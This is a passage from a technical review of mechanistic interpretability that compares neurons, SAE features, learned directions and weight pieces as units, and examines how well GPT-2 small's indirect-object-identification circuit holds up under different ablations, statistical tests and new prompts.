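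The usual objection to treating neurons as components is that one neuron can respond to unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features if the features point in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The features interfere little as long as they rarely occur together, but all three change the first neuron's input. A narrow task can hide the fact that a neuron responds to several things, because the prompts may contain only one of them.

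The debate over "knowledge neurons" shows how hard it is to assign a meaning to a neuron. In 2021, Dai and colleagues proposed that small sets of neurons in BERT, an early language model, express individual facts. They identified these neurons by estimating how much each one contributed to the model's fill-in-the-blank answers. Suppressing the neurons lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it.

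Changing a model's answer by intervening at some place in it doesn't show that the model stores the fact there. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by Hase and colleagues in which weight edits changed facts whether or not the edited weights seemed to contain them. Similarly, Wu and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 XL which found that a neuron's activity can closely track a concept even when the neuron has little or no effect on predictions that use it.

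### Features that a second network learns

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. An SAE rewrites an activation x as

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

where b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are fixed directions and the fᵢ are the strengths of the features. There are many more features than coordinates, but only a few are active on any token. In the example with two neurons, an ideal SAE would learn three directions, one for each feature. A related network, the transcoder, learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using sparse features, so it replaces the layer's computation instead of redescribing its result.

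Features can be a useful source of hypotheses. In the IOI task, they led Kissane and colleagues to hypothesize that "and" plays a role in the position signal, which the team could then test on the original model.

Unlike heads and neurons, SAE features come with an error term. Keeping it in a circuit leaves part of the computation unexplained, and dropping it changes the model. Arora and colleagues treated the error as a unit in their comparison, so even a small SAE circuit could include an uninterpreted remainder. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) warn that circuits built this way may partly reflect the analyst's chosen abstraction rather than the model's own mechanism.

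The features also depend on the SAE. A larger SAE may split a feature into several narrower ones, such as a feature for names into features for different kinds of names. In feature absorption, a general feature doesn't activate on some tokens because a more specific feature covers them. The general feature then appears to have exceptions that may not exist in the model. Braun and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't seem to provide a canonical set of units.

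A plausible label can also mislead. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts and looked for SAE features that were more active when the model failed. The strongest of the 24,576 features was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only on the 45 prompts in which someone gives away "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of those prompts and 7.5% of the rest.

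The experiments don't show that the wrong sense of "keys" was confusing the model. Removing the feature's contribution didn't help, as accuracy on those prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. A classifier using the raw activations also predicted failure just as well as one using the top 100 features. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new prompts with other random seeds, "the keys" still caused failures, but this feature was the strongest in only one of five runs. They also counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with choosing between the two names.

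The concept-locating track of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark compares SAE features with other units more systematically. For each task, the researchers wrote a simple algorithm that a model might use, with a variable for an intermediate result. A method must find the part of an activation that represents this variable. To test the method, they replace only that part with its value from another prompt and check whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, but 30 + 47 does not. If the method has found where the model represents the carried digit, copying that part from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

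The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. DAS learns directions using the algorithm's predictions. The middle three methods learn which units to swap, choosing among the activation's ordinary coordinates, its principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or SAE features.

| What the method swaps | Position of the right choice, colour questions (Llama-3.1) | Position of the right choice, easier science questions (Gemma-2) | Carried digit (Llama-3.1) | Country of a city (Llama-3.1) |
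|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from DAS | 77 (91) | 76 (88) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Selected coordinates | 66 (73) | 63 (80) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 64 (81) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 54 (70) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| The whole activation | 46 (68) | 43 (74) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

SAE features did worse than ordinary coordinates in all four columns, which shows that SAEs made these particular variables harder to isolate. Mueller and colleagues describe SAE features as no better than "neurons", but they use that word for any coordinate of an activation. In these tests the coordinates belong to the residual stream, so the result doesn't show that MLP neurons are better units than SAE features. It also doesn't show that individual coordinates have meanings, since a method can select many coordinates that together cover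 a direction none of them represents alone. The poor results for the carried digit may just mean that the models don't add this way.

### Directions in activation space

DAS did best in these comparisons, which suggests using learned directions as components. Individual neurons are then a special case, because patching a neuron is the same as patching along that neuron's axis, as Grant and colleagues note. If v is a direction of length 1, patching along v gives

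patched activation = base + ((source − base) · v) v

where "base" is the activation on the prompt under study and "source" is the one on the other prompt. DAS uses gradient descent to choose v so that the patch has the desired effect on the answer.

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can succeed by creating a route that the model doesn't normally use. For example, a layer might have two units. No later part of the model uses unit 1. The model multiplies unit 2 by 2 and adds the result to the output, but unit 2 is always 0. The layer's activation is (1, 0) on the base prompt and (5, 0) on the source prompt, so the layer contributes nothing to the output on either prompt.

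| What the analyst patches | Patched activation | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (5, 0) | 0 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both units | (5, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (3, 2) | 4 |
| The direction (1, −1)/√2 | (3, −2) | −4 |

Patching along (1, 1)/√2 uses the difference in unit 1 to switch on unit 2. Makelov and colleagues' toy network also has a third unit, which copies the input to the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the patch gives an output of 4 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had changed to 5. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the first two units carry the input, although the third unit alone produces the output in a normal run.

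Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it in the IOI task. Its 3,072 neurons write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output. Patching the whole layer from a prompt with the names in the other order increased the logit difference by 8%, but patching only along a direction DAS had learned there lowered it by 46.7%. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of that direction that the layer's output matrix ignores, the drop shrank to 13.5%.

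They did not conclude that all learned directions are misleading. In the residual stream after layer 8, a learned direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, and the drop was still 127.5% in a similar test. A drop above 100% means the average preference reverses. This direction also agreed with what they already knew about how the Name Movers use the position signal.

Wu and colleagues replied that these results are facts about distributed representations, not illusions. They argued that normal activations usually vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may well include such directions. They applied the same test to the toy network's third unit, which does carry the input. When they removed the part of its direction that the output ignores and patched along the rest, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject this unit.

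That calculation uses the shortened direction, but the formula for a patch requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling to that length restores the output to 5, both for this direction and for the misleading one, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The toy output depends on only one direction, so any part left after the removal must lie along it. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate the two directions in the toy network. But this doesn't refute the result in GPT-2 small, where the layer's output has hundreds of dimensions.

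They also objected to the evidence from GPT-2 small. The direction in the MLP changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they consider a failure to find anything. A large percentage drop in the logit difference can also be trivial if the difference was tiny at the start. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection in their paper. The model's logit difference is usually about 3.5, and several components often perform the same function, so three components that each lowered it by 47% would reverse the answer.

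Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of patching directions at right angles to one another add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. In the table above, 4 and −4 add up to 0. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the activation that contains it only if the remaining directions push the output the opposite way.

DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last layer's output at the final position, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as changing the prompt did, and the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 across six small models. They then changed only the objective, training the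 direction to match the effect of changing the prompt, and its effect came close to that target in fourteen models. So an unusually large effect is not evidence that a direction isolates a concept unusually well.

The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B allows a similar check. Ablating all of head 13.7 removed 67% of the model's preference for the right verb. Ablating one of the head's 256 learned directions removed 71%, and ablating the other 255 raised the preference by 4.5%. These two effects nearly add up to the effect of the whole head, and the effect of the other 255 is small, so in this case the one direction does seem to contain almost everything the head contributes to agreement.

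### Pieces of the weights

The units described so far are all parts of a model's activations, but the model's computation is in its weights. Braun and colleagues therefore propose dividing the weights instead. They argue that if a model has a single mechanism for the fact that the sky is blue, this mechanism corresponds to one pattern of weights, even though it may involve neurons in several layers. Removing this pattern should change the output when the model uses the fact and have no effect otherwise.

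Attribution-based parameter decomposition starts with a set of components that each have as many parameters as the whole model. Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, then trains those few to reproduce the model's output without the rest. It also penalises components that are more complicated than necessary. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one with more features than dimensions and one whose mechanisms span several layers. Its reliance on gradient-based attribution is a concern, because such attribution can badly underestimate a component's effect.

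Storing a full-size copy of the model for every component also takes a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, each piece has 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. Neurons already divide an MLP's output matrix this way, since each neuron reads one number and writes one vector, but the new method learns the directions during training. When a mechanism involves several pieces, a further step is needed to group those pieces.

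*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended this method to transformers. The method recovered the expected two steps in a toy model with induction heads, and it found pieces for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2 small. In October 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied parameter decomposition to all 24 weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The researchers allowed for 38,912 pieces, but training used only about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. Explaining a single token could therefore still mean interpreting a couple of hundred pieces.

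Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead trained models that are easier to divide. They forced most weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and, for each of 20 simple tasks, looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well. Each circuit's units were individual neurons and single channels through which a layer reads or writes. They replaced the value of every unit outside the circuit with its average over ordinary training text, which is stricter than averaging over prompts for the same task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

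In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections.

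Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list is nested, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Even a single weight can have an interpretable role in a weight-sparse transformer. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights have such a role, a much larger share than in dense models.

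However, these models are extremely inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To study an existing model, they trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. The results are preliminary, and any translation errors would raise the same doubts as the error term of an SAE.

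### What a good unit would have to satisfy

Braun and colleagues give three conditions for dividing up a network: the pieces should add up to the original weights, the model should need few of them on any input, and each should be as simple as possible. Evidence on other units suggests further conditions.

A unit should do the same thing wherever it is active. Gao and colleagues checked the units in their quotation-mark circuit across the full range of training text, and some but not all had a single meaning throughout. Few studies of ordinary models include this check, and a neuron that seems to represent "plural" on agreement sentences might fail it.

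An intervention on a unit should also reveal something that happens in a normal run. A simple check is to compare it with patching the whole activation at the same place. This would have raised doubts about the direction in GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP. Ideally, the analyst would also identify the unit without training on the answer that the unit is meant to explain. Neurons and heads meet this condition automatically, and SAE features meet it because they are trained without reference to the task. DAS directions don't meet it.

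These conditions can conflict. Neurons leave no remainder, but a circuit may need hundreds of them. A DAS direction can summarise a head's whole contribution in one number, but the analyst has to know what to look for before training it. SAE features don't require the analyst to know this in advance, but they leave an error term.

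## How well does the indirect-object circuit survive retesting?

The main evidence for Wang and colleagues' circuit is that it recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. Other researchers have repeated this measurement with different ablations, applied stricter tests and tried the circuit on new prompts. The list of heads has held up fairly well, but the percentage depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The circuit also matches the model's average behaviour much better than its behaviour on single prompts.

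### Six choices behind one percentage

Testing a circuit means ablating part of the model, and there are many ways to do this. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that an analyst has to make:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test of the whole circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Layers, heads, neurons or learned features | Heads |
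| What to ablate | Whole units, edges between them, or complete paths from input to output | Whole units |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value from another prompt | Average over prompts with three unrelated names |
| Token positions | All, or only those named in the circuit | Only those named |
| Direction | Ablate activations in a normal run, or restore normal ones in a counterfactual run | Ablate |
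| Which set to change | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The last two choices determine what a good result looks like. Ablating a good circuit should destroy the model's performance, while ablating everything else should preserve it. In a counterfactual run, restoring the circuit's normal activations should bring back the right answer, while restoring everything else should not. Restoring the circuit and ablating everything else both aim to match the full model, but restoring is the weaker test because the restored activations can also influence the output through connections outside the circuit. Ablating every other edge would block those connections.

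Miller and colleagues then varied the IOI test and found that the score moved in both directions:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use values from single prompts instead of averages | Lower (statistically significant for heads but not for edges) |
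| Ignore which token positions the circuit names | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Use prompts that name the subject first, not the indirect object | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

The result for edges is the most awkward. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, so ablating all other edges is the test that best fits their claim, and a circuit that scores well over 100% on it is not reproducing the model.

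Single prompts may lower the score because they supply wrong information as well as removing the right information. Miller and colleagues' test of another circuit, which recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, shows this. When they ablated the whole model with averages, its accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%.

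The order of averaging alone can change how much of the model's logit difference the circuit appears to recover. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The model's average is 2.25 and the circuit's is 2, so the circuit recovers 89% of the model's average. If we instead calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, which gives the lower figure here.

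The percentages vary widely between single prompts. With the ablation fixed, the middle half of the prompts alone spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The extreme values probably come from prompts on which the model's own logit difference is close to zero, so they are weak evidence about the circuit. The spread in the middle half is harder to dismiss. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have a low variance as well as a good average, because otherwise the search may have selected components whose errors happen to cancel.

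### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues used models whose mechanism they knew to find out whether these differences matter. The tool Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One such program computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

The attention head in the compiled model's second layer has a direct connection from the input, which it uses only for the position of each token. These positions are the same for every input, so replacing the activation on this edge with one from another input doesn't change the output. By that test, the edge isn't part of the circuit. Replacing the activation with zeros removes the position information and makes the model fail, so an analyst who used zeros would include the edge.

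Arthur Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation circuit as the reference when they tested three automated search methods, although all three methods replaced activations with those from other inputs, or approximated doing so. None fully recovered the reference circuit. Miller and colleagues changed the reference to match the methods' type of ablation and adapted two of the methods to score edges. All three then recovered the new reference circuit perfectly.

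Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit depends on the ablation as well as the prompts, because the ablation helps define the task. In the compiled model, an analyst has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation for including the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for isolating the choice between names.

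This is convincing as an explanation of replacement values, since different values remove different information. Even there, the recommendation is a little too simple, because zero ablation can also do unrelated damage. A circuit found that way might include components that are needed for neither IOI nor the decision to output a name.

The conclusion doesn't explain most of the other changes in the score. Averaging over more reference prompts gives a better estimate of the same average, and changing the order of averaging only changes how the analyst summarises the same runs, so neither alters the task. As Miller and colleagues say, the circuit's definition should settle whether to ablate heads or edges and at which positions, but the test that follows the definition most closely gives a median score over 100%. The large spread between prompts also appears under a single fixed ablation. The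 instability therefore comes partly from what the analyst is asking and partly from a real mismatch between the circuit and the model.

### Statistical tests

A score of 87% is hard to judge without a comparison. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests based on the idea of a circuit and applied them to an edge-level version of the IOI circuit. They ablated edges by substituting activations from prompts with unrelated names.

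| Test | What an ideal circuit would do | The IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Have a higher logit difference than the model on about half of the prompts (40–60%) | Had a higher one on 24% |
| Independence | When ablated, leave a remainder whose performance is unrelated to the full model's | Left a remainder whose performance was related (p = 0.01) |
| Minimality | Contain no unnecessary edges | Contained some |

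To set a standard for the minimality test, Shi and colleagues measured the effect of removing edges that should be unnecessary. They added a random path from input to output to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured the change, repeating this 10,000 times. They considered an edge of the original circuit unnecessary unless removing it had a larger effect than at least 90% of these removals. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges with little effect on its faithfulness. Faithfulness did not change steadily as they removed more edges, possibly because the circuit contains heads that work against the right answer.

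Two compiled models passed all three tests, so passing is possible. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences in a two-layer model passed two. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small failed all three, as did the IOI circuit.

These failures are less damaging than they look. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much, so a circuit that scored 3.49 whenever the model scored 3.50 would fail completely. The independence test can detect a weak relationship, perhaps one that arises only because some names are more common than others. Wang and colleagues already knew from their completeness test that their circuit was missing something, and these tests don't measure how much is missing.

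Shi and colleagues also found that the IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This is a weak test, since a random circuit of that size will usually lack some important edge. Ablating the IOI circuit also did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size. However, it did more damage than ablating the *entire* model, a strange result that disappeared when they ablated with zeros instead. They conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from ablating it.

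### The worst prompts

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which the circuit does worst. They combined 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 counterfactual prompts and calculated the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's for each of the million pairs. In their main experiment, the two prompts in a pair could mention different places and objects. They also ran a version in which the place and object had to match, as in the usual test.

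| Counterfactual prompt | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place and object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Same place and object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |

They defend the harsher version by arguing that changing the place and the object should do no harm, because nothing in Wang and colleagues' explanation depends on them. But the components outside the circuit still pass on information about the rest of the sentence. If that information comes from a different sentence, it may disrupt the heads in the circuit or the final prediction. Matching the place and object removed nearly 90% of the average divergence, so most of the divergence had little to do with identifying the right person. KL divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, whereas Wang and colleagues set out to explain the choice between two names.

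These objections don't explain the worst matched cases, in which the circuit often predicted the wrong name. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the model has to complete "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top prediction was "Stephen", with a logit of 17.8, while the circuit's was "Jacob", with a logit of 21.0, far above its next prediction. The sentence is ordinary, but the counterfactual prompt also happened to contain "Jacob", so the replacement activations may have pushed the circuit towards that name. Only four of the ten worst pairs shared a name in this way.

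The object in seven of those ten prompts was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the sentence is romantic. Across all the prompts in their main experiment, the circuit did especially badly on those with romantic objects, though it also did badly on those with some other objects. They did not look for the components responsible. Their prompts used only eight objects, so the circuit might do worse still on others.

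### Prompts with two repeated names

Wang and colleagues tested the model, but not the circuit, on prompts in which an extra sentence repeats the correct name. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested both in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their "DoubleIO" prompts mention the indirect object twice, for example by adding "Mary was happy" just before the final clause about John and the drink, and their "TripleIO" prompts mention it three times.

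| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's | New circuit's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

A circuit that discarded repeated names would fail on these prompts, which repeat both names, but the original circuit did better than the model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. In the full model, the Duplicate Token Heads can detect that both "Mary" and "John" occur twice, and later heads receive both signals. The circuit includes the routes into these heads only from the second "John", because an ordinary IOI prompt repeats only that name. Ablating everything else removes the information that "Mary" is repeated too, so the circuit avoids only "John", which is always the correct name to avoid.

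The attention patterns support this explanation. S-Inhibition Head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend much more to "John" even in the full model, which may partly explain why the model usually gets these prompts right.

So the analyst's choice of token positions effectively supplied the answer. This doesn't happen on ordinary IOI prompts, since only one name is repeated, and it doesn't invalidate the 87%. But it means a high score on a new kind of prompt isn't evidence that the circuit explains how the model handles such prompts.

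Nainani and colleagues then repeated Wang and colleagues' search on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. With ten edges from the second "Mary" added to the original 110 edges, the circuit recovered 77% of the model's logit difference on DoubleIO prompts. With another ten from the third "Mary", it recovered 79% on TripleIO prompts. This is good evidence that the list of heads applies beyond the original templates.

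The researchers did not fully explain what determines which repeated name the model avoids. Name order seems to matter a lot. On DoubleIO prompts, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when the indirect object came first and 1.20 when the subject did. Previous Token Head 2.2 attends about twice as much to whichever name appears first, so it may influence which name the model avoids.

### One mechanism or several?

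The same heads can do different things on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) extracts a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model, without patching. Its method, ACC++, traces the low-dimensional signals from earlier components that cause each head to attend where it does. The circuits for IOI prompts cluster by prompt structure, and the heads receive systematically different signals in different clusters, which Franco interprets as different mechanisms for identifying the right name. Circuits for IOI prompts in several languages also share components, but the signals between those components are often specific to a language.

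An average over all prompts would hide such differences. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) showed this in Llama-3.1-8B by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and tracking which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the separate circuits. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

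Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task. For IOI, these included sentences with two or three people and sentences with single letters instead of names. They found a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges for each variant and checked whether it worked nearly as well on another variant as that variant's own circuit.

| Pairs of IOI variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
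|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The four pairs in the last column are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms, because when only one circuit in a pair transfers, one variant might just need everything the other does plus something extra. The DoubleIO circuit may be an example, since it adds ten edges to the original.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before looking for circuits. They score every edge on every prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. In GPT-2 small, the method sorted a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts into seven clusters without using task labels, and no cluster mixed the two tasks. Four clusters contained IOI prompts, partly divided by variant. The method also separated the variants in all four IOI pairs where neither variant's circuit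 transferred to the other. For pairs with some transfer, its clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups, so it seems to detect only large differences.

Circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models, changing only how common the tokens were. The edges differed between rare and common tokens, and also between repeated searches on equally common tokens. But edges found for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

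The list of edges is therefore weak evidence that there are several IOI mechanisms. The failures to transfer and the different signals that Franco found are better evidence, because they concern what the circuits do. It seems most likely that GPT-2 small uses much the same heads on many kinds of IOI prompt but doesn't follow the same procedure on all of them.

### Other models

In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues examined IOI in Pythia models of different sizes, and Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise their result as consistent circuits across scales. This is encouraging, but the roles of individual heads may be less certain. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, which the 2024 study had labelled a previous-token head. On 150 samples of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the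 time. The head may still attend mostly to the previous token on IOI prompts, in which case the label describes its role in that task rather than its general function.

Much smaller models can also perform the task. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2026), a one-layer model with two attention heads and no MLPs or normalisation learned a symbolic version of IOI perfectly. The two heads play additive and contrastive roles, respectively. A two-layer model with one head per layer did about as well, mainly by using the first layer's output to control where the second layer attends.

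These models show that the IOI task doesn't require 26 heads in seven classes and that models can solve it in more than one way. Correct performance on IOI is therefore no reason to expect a model to contain a Name Mover or an S-Inhibition Head. These models don't show that GPT-2 small's circuit is wrong, because GPT-2 small learned to predict ordinary text and its heads have many other uses.

### The published circuit as an answer key

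Despite these doubts, researchers have often used the IOI circuit to test automated methods, scoring each method by how many of the published heads or edges it recovers. Any mistakes in the circuit then become mistakes in the scores. For example, suppose a published circuit has 100 edges, of which 20 are unnecessary, and omits 10 edges that matter. A perfect method would find the 80 necessary edges and the 10 missing ones. Scored against the published circuit, it would be counted as missing 20 edges and making 10 false discoveries. Miller and colleagues showed with a compiled model that a method can also lose credit just because it uses a different ablation from the one used to define the reference circuit.

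The problem is worse when the method being tested is a language model that was trained on the published answers. Haklay and colleagues built a research agent from Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025. They gave it the components of six published circuits, and it ran its own experiments to work out what each component does. GPT-5 then judged which of the published descriptions best matched each explanation. The agent seemed competitive with human researchers, though it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results to interpret in one go.

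But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit, it listed the heads by number and described their functions. It named all three Name Movers and all four S-Inhibition Heads, but it also listed head 1.4, which isn't in the circuit, as a Duplicate Token Head. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. None of this was obvious from the agent's work, because Claude did not mention that it recognised the task and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. Claude could also guess a plausible mechanism, without any experiments, for a circuit that it did not say it knew.

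To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled versions of them. Its accuracy on IOI dropped substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, which would not have happened if it had been reciting the answer. With less noise, its accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because it filled the gaps from memory or because it could still detect the real pattern.

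Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't need known correct answers. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. For every pair of heads in a circuit, they exchanged the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, those that determine what it writes. They used the resulting change in output as the distance between the two heads, then scored how well a proposed grouping puts similar heads together, from −1 to 1. The published classes of IOI heads scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups. This score is modest, but it supports Wang and colleagues' classification without relying on anyone's description of what the heads do.

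## Would another analyst find the same components?

The weight-exchange test supports the published classes of IOI heads, but it starts from a list of heads chosen by one group of researchers. Another group, using other accepted methods, might have found a different list that passes the same tests. In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if the data could in principle single out its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extended this idea to neural networks, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a fixed set of tests. They call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour in the same way but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

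### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly when everything else in the network was removed.

Méloux and colleagues then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. The reading depends on where an analyst draws the line between "true" and "false". For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs can take the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if anything above 0.5 counts as true, but an AND gate if the line is at 1.5. They accepted a reading of a circuit if each gate's value followed from the gates that feed into it. The 85 circuits averaged 536 acceptable readings each.

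They also worked in the other direction, choosing an algorithm and then looking for neurons that implement it. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". To test a match, they swapped intermediate values between inputs and checked whether the network's answer changed as the algorithm's would. Both algorithms they tried passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

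The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

These counts overstate how many rival explanations there are. A circuit with superfluous neurons still counts as perfect, so many of the 85 are probably other circuits in the count with extra neurons added. XOR is also so simple that a circuit only has to get four input combinations right. But two different algorithms both passed a strict intervention test, and that result is harder to dismiss. Preferring the smallest circuit would not resolve the disagreement, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

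Méloux and colleagues accept that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. For example, *CircuitSteer* (2026) found that circuits from two samples of data in Gemma-2-2B shared only 58–77% of their combined edges, but the vectors built from them to steer the model's behaviour were nearly the same. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know which process produced an answer.

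### Edge scores vary from prompt to prompt

Sampling error can also lead two analysts to different circuits, though unlike non-identifiability, it would disappear with unlimited data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much edge scores in GPT-2 small vary between prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean with exact patching, and often larger than the mean with edge attribution patching.

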